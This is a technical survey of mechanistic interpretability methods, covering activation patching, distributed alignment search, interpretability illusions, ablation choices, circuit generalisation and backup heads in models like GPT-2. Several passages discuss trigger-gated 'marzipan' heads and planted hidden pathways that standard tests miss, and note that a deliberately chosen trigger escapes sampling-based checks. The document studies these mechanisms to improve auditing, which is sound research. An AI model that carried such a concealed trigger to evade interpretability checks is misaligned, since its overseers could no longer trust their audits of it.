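The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions on which the patched network gives the same answer as the algorithm. In one of Geiger and colleagues' tasks, the answer is "true" if two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D). DAS found the two intermediate variables, whether each pair is equal, in the first layer of a small network with 100 per cent IIA. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60 per cent, where guessing gives 50. These are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

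Even a perfect IIA score can leave it unclear which variable a subspace encodes. In a BERT language model that judged whether one sentence entails another, DAS found a subspace for the variable "this word entails that word", again with 100 per cent IIA. Geiger and colleagues then trained a further rotation inside that subspace and split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The model had stored the words themselves, from which the relation could be worked out later.

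With DAS, the researcher must also guess k, the dimension of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a variant, *Boundless DAS*, that learns the dimension along with the rotation. Both DAS and Boundless DAS can select only linear subspaces.

### A direction built from two unused coordinates

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching a subspace can succeed through a part of the network that plays no role in the behaviour. Take an activation with two coordinates, c and d. The coordinate c carries the feature, being 1 on some prompts and −1 on others, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use d, which is 0 on every prompt. Let the output equal d. Now patch from a prompt with c = 1 into one with c = −1:

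| What the patch replaces | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| c alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| d alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| the whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| the direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The source has the value 1/√2 along v = (1, 1)/√2, and the base has −1/√2. These differ by √2, so the patch adds √2v = (1, 1) to the base and turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The two prompts' activations differ only in c, but the patch affects the output only through d. No prompt produces the patched activation. Makelov and colleagues call c causally disconnected and d dormant, and they call the apparent discovery of a variable an interpretability illusion.

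MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units, and an output matrix W_out maps them to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The nullspace of W_out therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changing the hidden activation within the nullspace doesn't affect the MLP's output, but the activation still varies there from prompt to prompt. Makelov and colleagues argue that if one component passes a feature to another through the residual stream, any MLP between them is likely to contain an illusory direction. The MLP receives the feature as input, so some direction in the nullspace probably correlates with it. And because W_out can write in any direction of the residual stream, changing the activation along some other hidden direction can have the same effect on the residual stream as changing the feature.

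### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the position signal in IOI, which indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. This signal is most of what the S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, pass to the Name Movers. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it made no significant contribution. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two opening names.

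| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| that direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| that direction without the part the Name Movers' queries cannot use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

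A reduction of 100 per cent means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. In the MLP, intervening along the trained direction removed nearly half of the preference, although replacing the entire activation slightly strengthened it. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's nullspace component, which cannot affect the output on its own. In the residual stream, the three interventions had similar effects.

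Overfitting does not readily explain the MLP result, because Makelov and colleagues evaluated the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. The illusion also appeared in 100-dimensional subspaces. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction, and its effect was stronger, which suggests that the direction depends little on what the MLP had learned.

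They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one trained direction with an activation from a prompt about the Colosseum could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect vanished when they removed the direction's nullspace component, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

Editing weights instead of activations does not prevent this error. Rank-one model editing (ROME) changes a fact by adding the outer product of two vectors to W_out. Makelov and colleagues constructed a one-direction activation intervention that closely matched ROME in layers 20 to 35, and it also failed once they removed its nullspace part. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, as earlier researchers had observed.

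### What Wu and colleagues dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers who developed DAS reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful representation may well lie partly in the nullspace, because earlier layers can produce variation along directions that don't affect later layers.

Their main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third value, h₃, carries the signal. If x is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along h₃ gives 5. Patching along only the part of h₃ outside the nullspace gives 1.8 by their calculation, so the test would reject h₃, the one direction that everybody accepts.

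The result depends on whether the vector is rescaled after its nullspace part is removed. Wu and colleagues patch with the shorter vector that remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and say that this makes the discrepancy worse. In this network, rescaling reduces the discrepancy. The rescaled patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden values, and the output is exactly 5. But the illusory direction, which combines h₁ and h₂, also gives 5 after the same treatment, so both directions pass the test. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect and the faithful direction keeps 20 per cent. Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot distinguish the two directions here, although the network is an extreme case. It has a single output number, so the useful parts of all directions differ only in length, whereas W_out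 in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues also regard the IOI result as a failure to find anything, because an IIA of about 4 per cent is far below the model's accuracy on the task. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The arithmetic is correct, but GPT-2 small starts with a much stronger preference for the right name. Cutting its logit difference of 3.5 by 46.7 per cent lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a large effect for one direction in one MLP.

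Their rerun shows why a low IIA is hard to interpret. DAS reached an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP, close to the original results, but 0 per cent for each attention head in layer 8 on its own. Leaving heads 8.6 and 8.10 out of the full set caused the largest drops, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that both are S-Inhibition heads. Yet the IIA for these two heads together stayed below 20 per cent. IIA counts only flipped answers, so a component that supplies part of a signal can score zero. The 4 per cent therefore does not show that the MLP is irrelevant, though the −8 per cent from replacing the whole MLP is better evidence that it is.

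The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction matches an algorithm that returns the source's answer, and Wu and colleagues expect it to fail on other facts. The experiment still shows that an effective direction can exist where the MLP as a whole does nothing, but it does not show that properly trained DAS would select such a direction.

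Researchers still disagree about what such a direction means. In the two-coordinate example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 moves the output up by 1 and patching along (1, −1)/√2 moves it down by 1. One could say the activation contains no variable that matters, or that it contains two whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge both descriptions but prefer the first, because exact cancellation seems unlikely to be common and illusory directions appear even with random weights. Their preference also assumes that heads and MLPs are the right units of explanation, since a rotation that mixed their activations could exchange the "illusory" and "faithful" directions. Wu and colleagues treat the same facts as discoveries about distributed representations. Further patching experiments on the same MLP could not easily settle this, because both sides predict the same outputs.

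### Variables that do not lie along a line

DAS may also miss a variable the model uses if that variable has no linear subspace of its own. Evidence that such variables exist is mixed.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They then grouped the dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions. In both models, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, as did the months. They present interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as evidence that these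 circles are the units the models compute with in calendar arithmetic.

A circle is a problem for DAS only if the researcher chooses too few dimensions. On an idealised circle with Monday at (1, 0), Wednesday is two-sevenths of the way round, at (−0.22, 0.97). Patching only the horizontal coordinate from Wednesday into Monday gives (−0.22, 0), a point near the centre that corresponds to no day. Patching both coordinates gives Wednesday exactly. Engels and colleagues point out that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

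The shape inside the subspace matters more when an intervention uses values between those of real inputs. Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously, with early hours shifted towards the previous day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, instead found seven separate states, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. As they moved an early-layer activation round the circle at constant speed, the model's later activations and output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much as clock times did. Moving along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for events such as a train's departure. An interchange of the whole weekday plane is safe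 under either reading, because it inserts a position that a real input produced.

A stronger counterexample comes from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024). The networks in question, which read a sequence one token at a time into a single running vector, had to repeat what they had read. The smallest ones distinguished positions by order of magnitude. In simplified form, the vector for a three-token sequence would be

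h = e(first) + 0.1 e(second) + 0.01 e(third)

with all three tokens represented along the same directions. Patching any of those directions changes several positions at once, and no rotation separates them. An intervention that takes the scale of each position into account can still do it, and Csordás and colleagues trained interventions of that kind. But larger networks of the same type did have linear representations, so the result refutes the claim that networks use *only* linear representations without showing that large transformers depart from them often.

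### Why a more flexible search is worse

If a model represents some variables nonlinearly, the search can replace the rotation with a nonlinear function. Causal abstraction permits this because its definition requires only that the function be invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without further restrictions on the function, the resulting test cannot distinguish which algorithm a network uses, because under five assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it.

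The assumptions are fairly mild. There are countably many inputs, as with text. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations, and every possible output is reachable from some activation. The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, and it solves the task. Under these assumptions, an unrestricted function can work as a lookup table. It identifies each input from its activation, assigns it the algorithm's value, and maps each patched combination to an activation that produces the required output.

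Sutter and colleagues then trained such functions, using invertible neural networks of various sizes. On the equality task, rotations had found the two equalities in the first layer but not the third, which seemed to show where the network computes them. With the flexible functions, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, and it exceeded 80 per cent even in a network with random weights. Geiger and colleagues had also found above-chance IIA on random networks using rotations, but only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

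The IOI experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. The two smallest models never learn the task, and no model can do it before training. The flexible functions nonetheless reached 100 per cent IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, which starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer function scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage of training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

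That last result makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. In DAS, linearity is an assumption about how the model stores variables, and it also limits the search's ability to create a variable the model doesn't use. Dropping the assumption removes that limit, and nobody has a principled replacement that balances the function's complexity against its accuracy.

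Testing on new material detects only one of these failures. The flexible functions scored poorly when the test sentences used names absent from the training set, as a lookup table would. But the illusory direction in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP kept its effect on new names and templates. Such a direction can generalise well because it tracks a real difference between prompts and has a consistent effect on the output.

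### Is whole-component patching prone to the same error?

Replacing a whole component requires no training or choice of directions. In the two-coordinate example, it sets c and d together, giving (1, 0), and the output correctly stays at 0. The GPT-2 results are similar, with −8 per cent for replacing the whole layer 8 MLP and almost no effect in factual recall. Conflicting results from the two methods were the main evidence that the directions were illusory. DAS and whole-component patching therefore do not always fail in the same cases, even though both rely on forward passes and may use the same prompts.

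Agreement between the two patching results is less informative than this conflict. In the network with hidden values (x, 0, x), replacing the whole hidden layer with the source's values changes the output from 1 to 5, and so does patching the illusory direction. But the whole-layer patch works through h₃, which patching the illusory direction doesn't change. Whole-component patching can therefore expose a false direction only where the whole component has little effect.

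The residual stream after layer 8 has a large effect, so Makelov and colleagues needed other evidence for the direction they found there. They combined the query matrices of the three Name Movers and found that 91 per cent of the direction's length lay in the dimensions those matrices can use, compared with about half for a random direction. They also used a gradient to compute the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones about 0.03. The query matrices are model weights, which training the direction did not affect, but Makelov and colleagues chose those three heads based on Wang and colleagues' patching experiments.

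Whole components can also cancel one another. If one head writes a signal and another writes its negative, replacing either alone changes the output even though the pair contributes nothing. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 in the two-coordinate example has a similar effect. The Name Movers and Negative Name Movers partly oppose each other in this way. If two such signals cancel inside a single MLP, replacing the whole MLP will miss both. DAS searches a continuous range of directions for the one with the largest effect. Whole-component patching involves no such selection, because a researcher can report the effect of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

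## What do tests on running models miss?

Patching a whole component does not require searching for a direction, but like ablation, EAP and DAS, it still depends on forward passes. These tests therefore cover only the prompts that a researcher runs, and their interventions can put the model into a state that no prompt produces.

### A head that the prompts never trigger

Suppose an attention head outputs zero unless the prompt contains the word "marzipan", in which case it makes the model reply in French. A researcher studies the head with ordinary IOI sentences. Activation patching replaces a zero with a zero, as do zero, mean and resample ablation. EAP multiplies a gradient by a change of zero, and DAS, applied to the head's output, has no variation to work with. All these methods show no effect from the head, which is correct for these prompts. Their agreement adds no evidence about other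 prompts, because every test used the same kind of sentences, none of which contain "marzipan".

Random sampling helps only if the trigger is common enough. If "marzipan" occurs in one prompt in a million, a sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Even if one sampled prompt includes it and the head shifts that prompt's score by 5 logits, the average over the sample changes by only 0.0005 logits.

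The trigger also has to differ between the clean and corrupted prompts, because patching misses what they share. The effect has to change the metric too. For example, a switch to French that lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the logit difference.

These choices also affect results in practice. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three Name Movers when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three with almost every variant of patching when they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause. They missed Negative Name Mover 11.10 when they used the probability of "Mary" as the score. That probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than that, and their threshold for detection was a drop of about 0.027.

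### Circuits outside the prompts that produced them

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how well circuits found on one version of a task work on other versions. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant. They then tested each circuit on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

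Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of task variants. They transferred in one direction for another 86 pairs and in neither direction for 7. In one task, the model reads a list such as "the key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must name what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In sequence completion, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

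A failed transfer shows that the first circuit does not adequately explain how the model handles the second set of prompts, but it does not prove that the model uses a different mechanism for them. Each circuit kept only the top 5 per cent of edges, so an edge that matters a little on the first variant and a lot on the second could have been left out of the first circuit.

A broader dataset does not necessarily reveal the difference. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of arithmetic and box prompts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of the circuits found on each task alone. But the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 per cent belonged to both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only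 to the arithmetic one and 55 per cent only to the box one. The search had merged two circuits, and the high faithfulness scores did not show this. A search could also merge circuits within IOI. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, and these fell into two clusters according to the order of the opening names.

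New prompts can also show that a circuit succeeds for the wrong reason. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the 26-head IOI circuit on IOI prompts with "Mary was happy" inserted after the opening clause. Both names then occur twice, so a procedure that discards repeated names has no name left to output. Another version mentions Mary three times.

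| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit does much better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the circuit, only the second "John" has a path into the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, because the paths from other words hardly mattered on the original prompts. The test ablates everything outside the circuit, including the paths that would carry the signal that "Mary" is also repeated. The S-Inhibition heads then receive a signal only about John, and the circuit gives the right name. In the intact model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

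The heads generalised well. Fresh searches on the new prompts found all the original heads, with edge overlaps of 92 and 85 per cent. But the simple algorithm failed, and the original prompts could not have exposed this failure because only one name repeats in them.

### What should replace a removed component?

Suppose a head outputs 4 when the repeated name came first in the opening clause and 6 when it came second. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, which is far from both values. Mean ablation replaces it with 5, which is closer, but the head never outputs 5 either. Resample ablation replaces it with 4 or 6, both normal outputs, but half the time the replacement conflicts with the other heads' signals about the order of the names.

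In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can harm performance. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. Researchers who want to know how much a component matters are interested in the effect of deletion, but an ablation score includes both effects.

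To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E[ L( M_a(X), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the full model's prediction on input X, M_a(X) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. Li and Janson use gradient descent, starting from the mean, to find a*, the constant with the lowest expected loss. Zero, mean and resample ablation also insert values that carry no information about the current input. The expected loss of any such method is an average over the expected losses of individual constants, so it cannot be lower than that of the best constant. Li and Janson therefore attribute any loss above that of optimal ablation entirely to spoofing.

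They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The last column compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which inserts values from the same sentence with different names.

| Ablation | Value inserted | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
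|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | average over the dataset | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | value from a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | trained constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the inserted value accounted for about two-thirds of the effect under mean ablation and nearly nine-tenths under zero ablation. Resample ablation inserts only values that the component really produces, yet it did worse than mean ablation by this measure, so a normal value in the wrong context can disrupt a model more than an average that never occurs.

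The value used to replace an ablated activation also affects how good a circuit looks. Under mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson found IOI circuits that were smaller than the one Wang and colleagues built by hand and had 84 to 85 per cent lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent lower loss.

Optimal ablation is still not a neutral way to remove a component. Li and Janson acknowledge that any constant used to replace the component's output may pass information to later layers. The constant is also optimal for only one dataset. If every prompt in that dataset calls for a name, the constant may help the model produce names in general, and the ablation will then fail to show that the component contributes to this.

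Automated searches that select circuits by faithfulness have the same problems. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same search method and found that the more faithful one sometimes reproduced held-out behaviour less well. In one setting with zero replacement, the more faithful circuit did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points among the pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly. This average excludes the pairs ranked correctly, so it is not the expected loss from relying on the score.

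### Activations that no prompt produces

Early work on factual recall corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping in a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a clear peak in MLP effects around layer 16. When they swapped the subject instead, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

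Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they found some evidence for this in the IOI heads. On clean prompts, the Name Movers gave "Mary" 58 per cent of their attention on average. With noise on the second "John", they gave 26 per cent to "Mary" and 21 per cent to the first "John". Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference when the corruption was a name swap, but only about half of it when the corruption was noise. Zhang and Nanda recommended matched prompts wherever possible, though they called this evidence tentative and did not dismiss all results from noise.

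Matched prompts keep the clean and corrupted runs normal, but the patched run combines activations from both, and the model may never produce that combination on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such activations divergent and give a geometric reason to expect them. Suppose the normal activations for some class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, with one activation at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Patching the first coordinate of the first into the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of 1.41r from the centre. They prove that enough patches of this kind will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also tested three methods in real use, including *Boundless DAS*, and found divergence in all three.

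Some divergence is harmless. If the next weight matrix maps a change to zero, as with the nullspace of W_out, the change does not affect the later layers' computation. Grant and colleagues count this as harmless for claims about the later layers' output. Divergence is harmful when it activates what they call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs but influences the output under the intervention.

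Their example has four inputs and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Normal class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u₁ and u₂ respectively. Class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. u₃ is inactive for all four.

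A common intervention adds the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B activation. The first class B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This makes u₁ and u₂ zero and u₃ 0.5, so the answer changes to "A" entirely through a unit that class A never uses. A researcher who looked only at the answer would count this as a success.

An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. The patched activation still gives "A" when the context value is below 0.75, but between 0.75 and 1 it gives "C", which no normal input would do in that range. They call this a dormant behavioural change. It refutes a claim about all context values but doesn't affect one limited to values below 0.75.

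### How often do interventions use hidden pathways?

Grant and colleagues had no general test for harmful divergence. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made one kind measurable by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, much like the "marzipan" head, so the models behaved as before. After an intervention, Liu and Chen switched a pathway off to see whether the result had depended on that pathway.

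DAS often found the planted pathways. Three types of pathway push individual neurons outside their normal range. With these types, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes in changing the model's choice between "he" and "she" came mainly through a pathway. The share was at most 7 per cent for the same types on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model's own signal is strong. A search for an effective direction will use a shortcut if the shortcut is easier than the model's normal mechanism.

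The patched activation's distance from normal activations did not identify the patches that succeeded through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, the two simplest distance measures did worse than chance, because these patches tended to stay closer to normal activations than patches that succeeded through the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in the activation can trigger the planted pathway, whereas altering the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one.

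Their own test holds every neuron downstream of the patch within the range it shows on normal prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. They also applied it to unmodified models. None of the successful whole-activation patches relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range, and at most 0.8 per cent of the successful standard DAS patches did. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 per cent of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement failed the test when they barred DAS from the main directions of variation.

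This is reassuring about standard interventions, but only for hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of range. The test caught 80 to 94 per cent of the false successes on planted pathways of this type, but at most 2.6 per cent when every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was abnormal. Nobody yet knows how common the second type is in ordinary models.

### Features of the activations or features of the model?

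A different criticism applies to methods, chiefly sparse autoencoders, that break activations into parts without accounting for how later layers use them. Some researchers argue that these methods find features of the activations (patterns that describe the data well) rather than features of the model (the variables it computes with).

Patterns in a network's inputs also appear in its activations. Suppose a network receives the temperature and the day's ice cream sales and processes them separately. Because the two rise and fall together in the data, the activations that represent them do too. A decomposition of those activations may produce a single "summer" feature that no part of the network uses.

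A sparse autoencoder can also combine variables that the network keeps separate. For example, if sentences are either French or English and either questions or statements, a later layer may use language and sentence type separately, so that two features describe each sentence. But a dictionary with an entry for each of the four combinations needs only one active entry per sentence. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few active entries, so they will tend to learn the combinations.

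The third reason is that a computation can leave variation in the activations that later layers don't use. For example, ten neurons can together approximate the square of a number if the next layer takes the right weighted sum of their outputs. Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space then affects anything, but the activations vary in other directions too. The output weights determine which direction matters, so it can't be identified from the activations alone.

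These arguments mostly do not apply to patching. In the last example, patching along any of the nine unused directions would show that they have no effect. The arguments do apply when a researcher patches along a direction taken from a decomposition, because a direction that only resembles the right one will usually have some effect.

Defenders of decomposition reply that a feature can be useful without being a unit the model itself uses. Someone who learns that a model represents "French question" has learned something about it, even if the model stores "French" and "question" separately. They add that interventions can rule out features with no effect. Critics answer that using later layers to repair a decomposition concedes their point that activations from one layer are not enough. Gradients can supply the missing information without anyone reading the weights. In the example with ten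 neurons, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is proportional to the output weights, so one backward pass reveals the direction.

The most important objection for a comparison of methods is that weights alone do not determine what a computation is about. Of two classifiers with identical weights, one could separate harmless messages from dangerous ones and the other cats from dogs, because their inputs represent different things. Someone who reads only the weights could describe the calculation exactly and still not know whether it matters for safety. Finding out what the inputs and outputs represent requires looking at data.

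### What more data can change

Testing more prompts shrinks the gaps in coverage at a predictable rate. If none of n randomly chosen prompts triggers a mechanism, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs on fewer than about 3/n of prompts. For 10,000 prompts the bound is 0.03 per cent, which still allows up to 300 cases a day in a system that answers a million prompts daily. The bound holds only for prompts of the kind sampled, so it does not cover a trigger that someone chose because it would not turn up in tests.

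The merged circuits require a different analysis because the mixed dataset already contained both tasks. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores before averaging, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

More data does little to solve the problem of abnormal activations. It makes the mean more precise, but the mean can still be a value the model never produces, as when 4 and 6 average to 5. Testing more contexts will expose some dormant changes, and Grant and colleagues think large evaluation sets are enough for many practical purposes, but ruling out such changes would require testing every possible context. More normal runs also show each neuron's usual range more accurately, but thousands of neurons have far too many combinations of values to sample.

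Researchers can reduce divergence by choosing very similar clean and corrupted prompts, but patching then misses more components.

For decomposition, the kind of data matters more than the amount. Adding a million more typical days would only confirm the "summer" feature, but adding cold days with high ice cream sales would separate temperature from sales. No dataset would be enough to identify the useful direction among the ten neurons from their activations alone.

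## How do backup components mislead patching and ablation?

Some attention heads contribute little in the intact model but much more once other heads are removed. More data from ordinary runs wouldn't show how a component behaves when another is missing, because every component is present in those runs. Testing components one at a time can then underrate both the heads that normally perform the task and the heads that replace them.

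### The backup heads in IOI

Wang and colleagues found backup heads when they ablated the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small and the model still preferred the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with zero ablation and measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact model | Name Movers removed |
|---|---|---|
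| 3 Name Movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 Backup Name Movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Ablating the Name Movers removed a contribution of 2.52 to the logit difference, but the logit difference fell by only 0.28. The backups offset 1.11 of the loss, and the 133 other heads offset slightly more. Those other heads include the two Negative Name Movers, which lower the correct name's logit less once the Name Movers are ablated.

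Ablating the eight backups alone also did little damage (0.30). Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.30 in damage, about twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67).

Redundancy can occur without self-repair. Components are redundant if several of them carry the same signal. Self-repair occurs when other components contribute more after one is ablated. Suppose two heads each always add 2 to a logit difference, and any positive total gives the right answer. Ablating either head leaves the answer unchanged, but there is no self-repair because the remaining head still adds 2.

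In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and found that later layers compensated, which is the self-repair the title refers to. They also described late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading token. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed part of the effect to layer normalisation. Removing a head's output can shrink the residual stream, and normalisation divides by the stream's size, so whatever remains has a larger effect. They attributed another part to a small number of MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

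### Patching moves a contrast, ablation removes a level

Patching and ablation can disagree about redundant components even when no self-repair takes place. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, a single-author preprint, proves this for a simple additive model. A carrier is a component that adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. The model's decision depends on the sign of a readout,

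s(x) = c + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

where α_i(x) is the strength of carrier i on input x, β_i is the effect of its direction on the readout, and c stands for everything else. In general c may also depend on the input, but a constant is enough here.

Take three carriers with β = 1 and let c = 0.5. Each carrier contributes +1 on input A and −0.5 on input B.

| Run | Calculation | Readout | Decision |
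|---|---|---|---|
| input A | 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 3.5 | A |
| input B | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 | −1 | B |
| input B, one carrier patched from A | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| input B, one carrier ablated | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 | −0.5 | B |

Patching any one carrier flips the decision, but ablating any one doesn't. Although both sets of measurements are correct, a researcher would call each carrier decisive from patching alone and dispensable from ablation alone.

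The general result follows by subtraction. Patching carrier i from A into B changes the readout by

β_i (α_i(A) − α_i(B))

which is the carrier's contrast between the two inputs. Ablating it on B changes the readout by

−β_i α_i(B)

which depends only on its level on B. In the example, the patch adds 1.5 and the ablation adds 0.5, and the readout has to rise by more than 1 to flip.

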